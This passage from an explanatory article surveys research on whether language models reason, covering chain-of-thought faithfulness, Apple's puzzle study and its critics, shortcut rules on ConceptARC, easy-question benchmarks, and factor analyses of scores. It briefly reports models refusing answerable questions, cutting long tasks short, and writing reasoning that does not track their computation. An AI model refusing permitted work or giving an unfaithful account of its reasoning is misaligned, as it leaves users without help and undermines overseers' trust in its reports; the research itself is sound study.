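| Cave-like | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Cave-like | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

Writing something before the path helped a great deal, and irrelevant records helped at least as much as correct ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed the two, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of irrelevant records grew. They conclude that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than whether the records make sense.

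The researchers then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. In the cave-like mazes, the model trained on correct records went from finding a correct path 56.2% of the time to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths that came with valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the mazes without loops, both figures rose slightly. Rewarding only answers can therefore make the steps worse, but doesn't always.

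The swap took place during training, so these models learned from the start to write irrelevant records. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model trained on correct steps would ignore wrong ones. A single error makes a whole record invalid, so 97.7% is a close match between valid records and correct answers. The match was much worse on problems longer than those in training. In the hardest group of these, only 51.8% of the correct paths had valid records.

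### Dots instead of steps

If irrelevant text can help, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation that more tokens allow. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested this by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots. One task was to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to zero in each position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A small model solved the task perfectly with dots and failed without them.

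The dots worked only after training on chains that broke the problem into parts the model could compute at the same time. Training on more natural chains, where later steps depend on earlier results, did not teach the model to use dots. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots.

Newer models do benefit from meaningless filler, even without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 problems such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21, and had it answer without writing out its working. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Dots, counting and the alphabet all helped about equally.

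The researchers could also read much of this hidden computation from the models' internal activity, recovering the intermediate values correctly 82–94% of the time across two models and four kinds of task. When they copied the internal state at the dots from one equation problem to another, the answer changed in about 35% of cases, so the model was using what it had computed there.

With dots in place of written steps, the intermediate values appeared in much the same order through the model's layers as when it answered immediately. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared internally just before the model wrote it down. In this simple case, the written steps tracked the computation.

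### Steps that don't affect the answer

A chain of thought may also mix useful steps with useless ones. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored each step by how much it affected the final answer. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer at once, and measured how far its confidence in its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because a step may matter only when the others are unreliable. The score is the average of the two effects:

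score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 90% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are not. The effects are 0.05 and 0.30, and the step's score is their average, 0.175. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, which means changing it moved the model's confidence by no more than half a percentage point on average.

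On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it. Useful and decorative steps were interleaved, so a reader can't find the useful ones by looking at one part of the chain.

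"Decorative" is slightly unfair to some of these steps. A check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the answer, but it would have mattered if the result had been wrong. People also write rough working that they never use. The finding shows that the average step is weak evidence of how the model got its answer, and that much of the effect on the answer comes from a minority of steps.

### Planted errors

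Two 2026 studies planted errors in chains of thought and let the models continue. One, *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), gave 13 models partly finished solutions to GSM8K problems, with and without a false calculation. In one problem, Mark has 42 + 14 buttons and gives away half. The altered solution put the sum at 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini continued from that number and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong number a typo and corrected it.

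| Model | Correct start | Start with a false calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

These results show a problem with testing faithfulness by changing a step. The small models followed the written steps, errors included, so they pass the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the right answer anyway, which could mean that it ignored the steps or read them and fixed the mistake. Testers have to read what the model wrote next to find out which, as with Gemini's remark about the typo.

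von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own chains. They used nine open reasoning models and only problems that all of the models had solved. At five points in each chain, they inserted things like a wrong step, a false fact, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered. Two of the strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with some reasoning between each.

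Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Adding "Wait" after an early, unrelated passage raised the share of logic problems that models reliably solved by about 20 percentage points. Paraphrasing a chain hurt accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it kept the meaning. The paraphrases had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style and often stopped early.

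Expressions like "wait" therefore change what the model does next. If only the logical content of the steps mattered, a faithful paraphrase would have been harmless. The wording evidently also affects the answer, in ways that a reader following the argument would miss.

### Approximate retrieval and the case against it

Kambhampati's hypothesis of approximate retrieval would explain many of these findings. He compares a chain of thought to mumbling words to jog your memory, where it barely matters what the words are as long as they bring back something useful. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, offer a more formal version, which they call speculative. For a task T, there may be some additional text A that makes a correct solution more likely:

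P(correct solution given T + A) > P(correct solution given T)

On one view, training teaches a model to write suitable intermediate text for each task, and that text need not make sense to people. Proponents cite DeepSeek's experience as support. An early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its chains, and its accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write readable English.

The main argument against the strong form of this view is that some problems need intermediate results. A single pass through a model has a fixed number of sequential stages, and Pfau and colleagues point out that adding dots does not remove this limit. Dots let a model do more work in parallel, but they don't let it write down a result and build on it. For long problems in which each step depends on the last, the tokens have to carry information about the problem.

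The experiments also give this argument some support. Small models carry planted errors into their answers, and removing the most influential steps sharply lowers accuracy.

Kambhampati and colleagues have a good reply to part of this, because they accept that the tokens help the model and deny only that users can rely on them as a readable account of how it reached the solution. A model could store its intermediate results in a form that means nothing to people, and the mathematical argument would still hold. William Merrill, who worked on both the theory and the experiment with dots, told Quanta Magazine that there is "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful in any sense."

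Bubeck dismisses much of the critical research, some of which does rely on small or outdated models. This objection is strongest against the maze experiments and weaker against Brauer and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, who included open models with around a trillion parameters. On current evidence, the claim that the content of the steps barely matters is too strong, but the warning against reading a chain of thought as a report of the model's computation is justified.

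### What outsiders can check

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their commercial models. A summary is a poor basis for checking the steps, because the summariser may have introduced any mistake it contains, and the original may have contained a wrong step that the summary doesn't show. Customers also can't edit the hidden chain and let the model continue, so Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal could test GPT-5.2 only by putting someone else's partial solution in the prompt.

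Summaries can even do harm. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who could not check a model's answer themselves saw it either alone or with its reasoning trace or a summary. The added text made them trust the answer more whether or not it was correct, so they accepted more wrong answers.

Open models allow much better tests, because researchers can read the full chain, change it and examine the model's internal activity. Results from open models may not carry over to the leading commercial models. The labs that make those models could run the same experiments on their own raw chains and publish how often changing a step changes the answer, without releasing the chains.

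Outsiders can still ask a closed model to include its full working in the answer, and mark that working. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks where possible, such as recalculating the arithmetic, running the code, replaying a record of tool use or checking a formal proof. They treat an AI marker's judgement as weaker evidence, and the inflated olympiad marks support their caution.

Checking the steps is useful mainly when the answer is hard to check directly, as with a claim about every row of Pascal's triangle. If the proof is valid, its conclusion holds however the model found it. But to predict whether the same model will get the next problem right, it would help to know which steps it actually used.

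## Whether failures and shortcuts show that reasoning is absent

AI models that solve research problems can still fail at puzzles and picture questions that most people find easy. They also sometimes reach the right answer using a rule that would fail on other problems. The third dispute is over whether these failures and shortcuts are evidence that the models don't reason. Critics think they are, while others blame faulty tests, poor image recognition or occasional slips.

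### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, without changing the basic task:

- In Tower of Hanoi, discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves them to another peg one at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding into the single empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
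- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers compared reasoning models with closely related models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking. They collected 25 attempts from each model at each size and used a program to check the moves.

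On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones.

As the puzzles grew larger and harder, the reasoning models at first used more tokens. As they approached this collapse, they began to use fewer, even though they were mostly well below their length limits. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini.

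Farajtabar and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. They concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

### How small errors add up

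Some of the collapse could occur simply because each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution. To move n discs, a solver has to move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the n − 1 discs back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, or 2^n − 1.

Suppose a solver makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected. It completes the puzzle with probability p^(2^n − 1):

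| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Almost 0% | 4% |

A Tower of Hanoi solver that is 99.9% accurate per move almost always fails with 12 discs, though it uses the same method as with five. A steep fall in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a solver has stopped reasoning or that it was never reasoning.

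However, random slips don't fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. If that means 95% accuracy, the same error rate per move would give 66% with eight discs and 18% with ten. But almost none of the solutions it tried in its chain of thought for eight or more discs were correct.

The position of the errors doesn't fit random slips either. If slips were random, the first one should come no earlier in a longer solution, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 discs and failed before move 50 with 12. Random slips also can't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles. The models seem to have handled the largest puzzles differently.

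### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The best-known reply is Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which blames the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

Lawsen's most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the scoring program counted every response as a failure. Those results are not evidence about reasoning. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, typically going wrong after about four moves in a puzzle that can be solved in 11. Neither length nor impossibility explains this failure. Farajtabar and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may have seen few of them in training.

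Lawsen also criticises the Blocks World test. The prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than one that merely works, but the scoring program accepted any working solution. A model that followed the instructions may have wasted effort on a requirement that didn't affect its score.

The argument about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes ten tokens, so 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the 64,000-token limit Apple set for Claude and DeepSeek. But nine discs need only about 5,000, and Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed before that point.

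Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models cut their answers short before they have to. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to avoid a long answer. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* describes similar tests by Goedecke, another critic of Apple's interpretation. In those tests, models decided early on that hundreds of steps were too many and didn't start. Such behavior would explain the fall in effort. A model that stops early has still failed the task, but its failure doesn't show that it couldn't work out the next move.

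Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. The models evidently knew the method, which may also be why Apple's hint didn't help them. But the puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so they could have recalled the program instead of working it out.

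A model with the right tools could also run such a program and get every move right. The model would choose the rules and the computer would apply them, much as a model proposes steps and Lean checks them. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose lab published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning.

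Apple's study also had no human comparison. The Brighter Side of News' *Thinking AI isn’t so smart after all, Apple study finds* reports Gary Marcus saying that most people can't solve the puzzle with eight discs either. If failing the puzzle proved that a model can't reason, it would also prove that most people can't.

Marcus still considers the result important. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents it as further support for Marcus's and Kambhampati's view that reasoning models are unreliable on problems unlike their training data. Kambhampati had earlier found a similar weakness in o1. Failures by several models on several classic problems make this view more plausible than a single failure would, but the flaws in the River Crossing and Blocks World tests weaken the case.

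### Whether newer models have the same fault

The models Apple tested are now well out of date. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were wrong and came from a training quirk in obsolete models. He said models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. He did not cite a rerun of the puzzles, but said it would be interesting to revisit them.

Kambhampati explains the same progress differently. He thinks Apple found the models' "inference horizon", the limit on how many steps their training lets them follow. Newer models have raised this limit unevenly, but he suspects that most of the time they still haven't learned the underlying algorithm.

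Rerunning Tower of Hanoi with more discs might not settle whether a model can apply any procedure it is given or depends on familiar examples. A model that can handle longer solutions would still fail eventually, but so would one that used the right algorithm and made one error in 10,000 moves. A better test would compare familiar puzzles with newly invented ones of the same length. A model that can apply any procedure should do about equally well on both, while one that depends on familiar examples should do worse on the new puzzles.

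### Right answers from unintended rules

Apple's study was about what wrong answers show, but right answers can also mislead. ConceptARC is a set of grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, each based on a simple concept such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on 480 of these puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked each model for the output grid and for the rule in words, then judged whether the rule used the intended concept.

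In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least common colours, sort their code numbers and choose the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer. But the code numbers are arbitrary labels for the colours in the text version of the puzzle, so assigning different numbers could break the rule without changing the picture.

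The table shows results for medium reasoning effort, with access to the programming language Python:

| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

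The third column applies only to the text version. People, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73% of the grids right, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. On text, o3 slightly outscored people but used the intended concepts less often. With images, however, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, so their scores made them look worse at finding rules than they were.

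The comparison with people is incomplete. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids, and nobody has tested whether people given rows of numbers would use the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues reply that others had used high scores on the text version to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the scores alone don't support that claim.

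The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its grid. The grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, which is some evidence that the model used the rule, but not proof. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so the models evidently don't have one fixed strategy per puzzle.

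Finding any rule that fits all the examples is a form of induction, so a model that uses an unintended rule hasn't necessarily failed to reason. But it didn't use the concept the puzzle was meant to test, and its success may not carry over to puzzles where the intended and unintended rules give different answers.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, checks for this by using more test grids per puzzle. It tested models with downloadable weights on 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid on 93% of puzzles but all ten on only 23%. If each puzzle had only one test grid, many of the puzzles it partly solved would have counted as fully solved.

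Its overall accuracy was 63%. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten grids on about 1% of puzzles. It did so on 23%, which suggests that it found a reliable rule for some puzzles and only a partial rule, or none, for many others.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles needing the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activity inside the models even when the puzzles looked different. They take this as a sign of stable abstractions, but they haven't shown that the models use them to produce answers. They also didn't test the leading commercial models, which now do very well on ARC-AGI.

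### Humanity's First Exam

A test of easy questions gives better evidence on current models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, introduces 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. About 58% of them include an image. In one, the image shows coffee mugs, and the question is how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

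The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Each original had to be easy to explain, easy for people and surprising for an AI model to get wrong. At least one model in a test panel also had to fail it at least once in four attempts. Four people then tried each original, and the researchers kept it only if three or more succeeded. People answered the remaining originals correctly 90.8% of the time, usually in about a minute.

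Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models six times. Single-try accuracy is the average share of correct attempts. The stricter family score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in all. If a model gets c of its six attempts at a question right, the chance that four attempts drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

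where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The family score multiplies this chance across the four questions. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family. Its single-try accuracy is 96%, but its family score is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

These are results for five of the models at their highest tested effort:

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Family score, all | Family score, mathematics and algorithms | Family score, vision |
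|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 points on the family score. Part of this gap is unrelated to reasoning or vision, because Opus refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

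An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual errors, mainly misjudging positions and directions or miscounting objects, and a second judge from another company gave almost the same figure. More thinking helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high improved its family score by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3 on vision. A model that miscounts objects may still reason correctly from what it detects, so most of these failures are weak evidence about reasoning.

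Some of the other mistakes are more relevant to whether models reason. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle in which a crucial detail had been changed. This looks like a shortcut based on recognition. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

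The families help distinguish a missing ability from a local fault. If a model couldn't do a type of task, it should fail all four versions. But among the top 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any failure had only one failed version. Different models also tended to fail the same version. On one spatial problem, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while there were few failures on the other three. Some detail of that version evidently caused the failures, even though the models could generally do the task.

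The failure rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that earlier models had already failed. There is also no human family score to compare with the models' scores. A person who answered 90.8% of questions correctly and made mistakes at random would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. A real person would probably repeat the same answers, right or wrong, and so might do considerably better.

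Different questions were hard for people and for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, which was one of the models' weakest tasks. So a question that is easy for people doesn't necessarily test the most basic part of a model's reasoning.

### SimpleBench

The SimpleBench team set out to find questions on which ordinary people still beat AI. The benchmark has over 200 multiple-choice questions in plain text, about space and time, social situations and tricks of wording. The human baseline is 83.7%. The team used to state on its website that this was higher than the score of every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has now crossed out that claim.

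The human baseline comes from only nine people. If their scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% margin of error on the average would be nearly 8 points, so the earlier human lead of 1.8 points was uncertain, and a small lead for a model would be too. Even so, the original argument that the models' failures showed a gap between their reasoning and ordinary people's has lost most of its support.

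### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. A student who knows how to multiply may still write 7 × 8 = 54 when tired, and one who doesn't may get full marks by copying. In the ConceptARC study, performance overestimated the models' competence on text and underestimated it on images.

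A single success is weak evidence of competence because a simple rule that uses no logic can still produce a valid conclusion. Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism that researchers have found inside models trained only to predict text. It lists the names in a passage, drops the repeated ones and outputs the one that is left. This rule would complete "All robins are birds. All birds are animals. So all robins are" with "animals", which is correct. It would complete "All robins are birds. All sparrows are birds. So all robins are" with "sparrows", which is absurd.

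A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks competence, because the failure could also come from a slip, a misread image, an ambiguous question or a length limit.

How much a tester can learn from one answer depends on what else could explain it. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability and that it has only a shortcut. A model with the ability would answer 90% of questions correctly, allowing for slips, and a model with only the shortcut would answer 80% correctly. A right answer then raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 53%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 33%. If the question is designed so that the shortcut works only 5% of the time, a right answer raises the probability to 95%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 10%.

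Apple's small River Crossing puzzle is more informative than its large Tower of Hanoi puzzles. A model might fail to list the 1,023 moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle because it made a few slips or stopped early, but neither is likely to explain repeated failures on a River Crossing puzzle with 11 moves.

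## Whether mathematics, science and coding scores stand for reasoning in general

The leading models now do extremely well on tests of mathematics, science and coding. The fourth dispute is over whether those scores also indicate how well a model can weigh legal precedents, plan a house move or judge what caused an accident. They would if reasoning were a single ability that technical tests sample fairly. If reasoning is instead several abilities that can improve separately, a high mathematics score may be good evidence of a model's mathematical ability but little evidence of its other abilities.

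Researchers test whether mathematics, science and coding scores reflect reasoning in general mainly by checking which scores rise and fall together across many models, and by training a model on one subject to see whether it gets better at others.

### How researchers infer hidden abilities

If two tests depend on the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. A correlation measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are invented scores for six models:

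| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| C | 2023 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| D | 2026 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Across all six, mathematics correlates almost perfectly with coding and at 0.81 with legal reasoning. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce such correlations. In the simplest version,

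score = loading × ability + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability, and the error covers anything peculiar to that test. A related technique, principal component analysis, leaves out the error term and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Here the first component captures about 90% of the variation in the three tests, so it is tempting to conclude that one general ability lies behind them.

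But within each year, the best model at mathematics is the worst at legal reasoning. The two scores rise together only because the 2026 models are better at both than the 2023 models. A law firm choosing among D, E and F by their mathematics scores would pick the one that is worst at legal reasoning.

Real data have the same weakness. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so later models do better than early ones at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of web text, and developers work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. Larger models also tend to do better on most tests, which has a similar effect.

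Epoch AI compared model rankings across more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. Its summary gives a median of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, although its methods note swaps these two figures. Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on the range of models compared. One of its tests covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank similarly on almost any test.

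### One factor or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed that a general intelligence, g, explains this. According to Krakauer, a single component typically captures 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Studies of language models often find one that captures more of the variation in models' scores, but their findings differ on what other components there are.

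Ryan Kearns describes two early studies in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The reasoning factor included mathematics but also BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, while two tasks they had labelled deductive fell under comprehension. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac tried to separate the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, including on-the-spot reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but couldn't. They settled on a general factor and a second factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

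Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in more recent scores. The studies used different methods, so the shares in this table are only roughly comparable:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
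| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a study of this kind needs tests covering most of the relevant aspects of intelligence, which took psychologists decades to develop. Krakauer's five tests are MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and a coding test, HumanEval. Four of the five are technical, so the 90% mostly describes how well technical tests agree, and it could not reveal a separate ability for legal or moral reasoning.

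Krakauer also looked for changes over time, using four of these tests. The largest component captured 92% of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The drop could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer treats it as provisional. Models released close together also differ less in overall strength, which by itself would weaken the correlations.

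Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on adapted psychological tests, including Raven's matrices. Scores on the image version of these puzzles had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but a strong one (0.87) with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, though the second figure is based on six models. This suggests that abstract visual puzzles measure something standard tests don't, but that could be the ability to interpret images as easily as reasoning, since the models did much worse on images than on text. Switching off reasoning in four models raised their accuracy on multiple-choice matrix puzzles in text. Long written working usually helps with mathematics, but here it seems to have steered the models towards wrong options.

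### Epoch AI's combined index

Even if nobody knows what the general factor is, it may be useful for prediction. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks, gives each model a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A model with capability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D. The slope α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A computer program chooses all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. It can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests.

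In Epoch AI's worked example, ARC-AGI and a machine-learning test called WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model with a capability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. At 150, the level Epoch AI assigns to GPT-5, the expected scores are 72% and 59%.

Ho and colleagues fitted an earlier version of the index to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation, but they had used the same scores to fit it. A better check used time horizons from METR, a group that estimates how long a task can take a human before a model usually fails at it. Among the 40% of models that Ho and colleagues set aside for validation, the index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

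The index predicts METR's measure well, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the check shows that an index built largely from technical tests predicts another technical measure. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning tasks, and they accept that no single number fully describes a model. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

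Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern using only benchmarks from 2023 onwards, including agent tasks, games and video. The largest component captures only about half of the variation in scores. Models score high on the second component if they are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of the top scorers on it are versions of Claude, hence the name, and GPT-5 is at the other end. The second component is only borderline significant, but it suggests that even two technical skills may not be interchangeable.

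### Separating ability from size

Kearns examined how much of the general factor reflects model size, using data from 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a multiple-choice benchmark. Its questions are more varied than those in most release tables and include formal fallacies, causal judgement, sarcasm and film recommendations. The average correlation between parts was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so size explained some of the agreement, but well under half.

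Kearns's structured capabilities model joins two existing methods. Scaling laws predict performance from size, while factor analysis treats each score as an imperfect sign of hidden abilities. In simplified form:

ability = weight × log(size) + remainder

score = S-shaped function of (loadings × abilities + error)

The first line lets two models of the same size differ in ability. The error term in the second line keeps one test's peculiarities, such as confusing wording, from distorting the estimates of ability.

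An ordinary factor analysis of the data gave one dominant factor, with 72% of the shared variation. The structured model instead gave three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers counting, simple parsing and detecting sentiment. The second covers logical deduction, fallacies, sarcasm and causal judgement. The third covers tasks with many steps, such as following objects as people swap them. Reasoning is spread over at least two of these factors, and none of the three corresponds to reasoning alone.

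Kearns's results do not fully support the conclusion that the general factor in earlier work is best explained as a stand-in for model size. A version with the S-shaped function but no information about size found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The S-shape therefore seems to have done more than the information about size to break up the dominant factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size explained only a quarter of the variation in the general factor.

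To test prediction, Kearns left out each of the 19 parts in turn and estimated abilities from the other 18. The next step was to learn how those abilities related to the missing part from the weakest 80% of models, and then predict the scores of the strongest 20%. These are the average squared errors on a transformed scale, where lower is better:

| Method | Error on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
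| Scaling laws based on principal components | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods that estimate abilities clearly beat size alone, so the other tests contain information about the missing one. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single part, which tests the order of events. All the questions are multiple-choice, so the study doesn't show whether these abilities would predict the quality of a written argument.

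### What makes a factor "reasoning"

A factor that predicts scores well still needs a name, and calling it reasoning is a further claim. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Timo Freiesleben argues that the claim makes sense only within a network of expected relations between reasoning and other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed such networks in 1955. Freiesleben applies the idea to language models in four steps:

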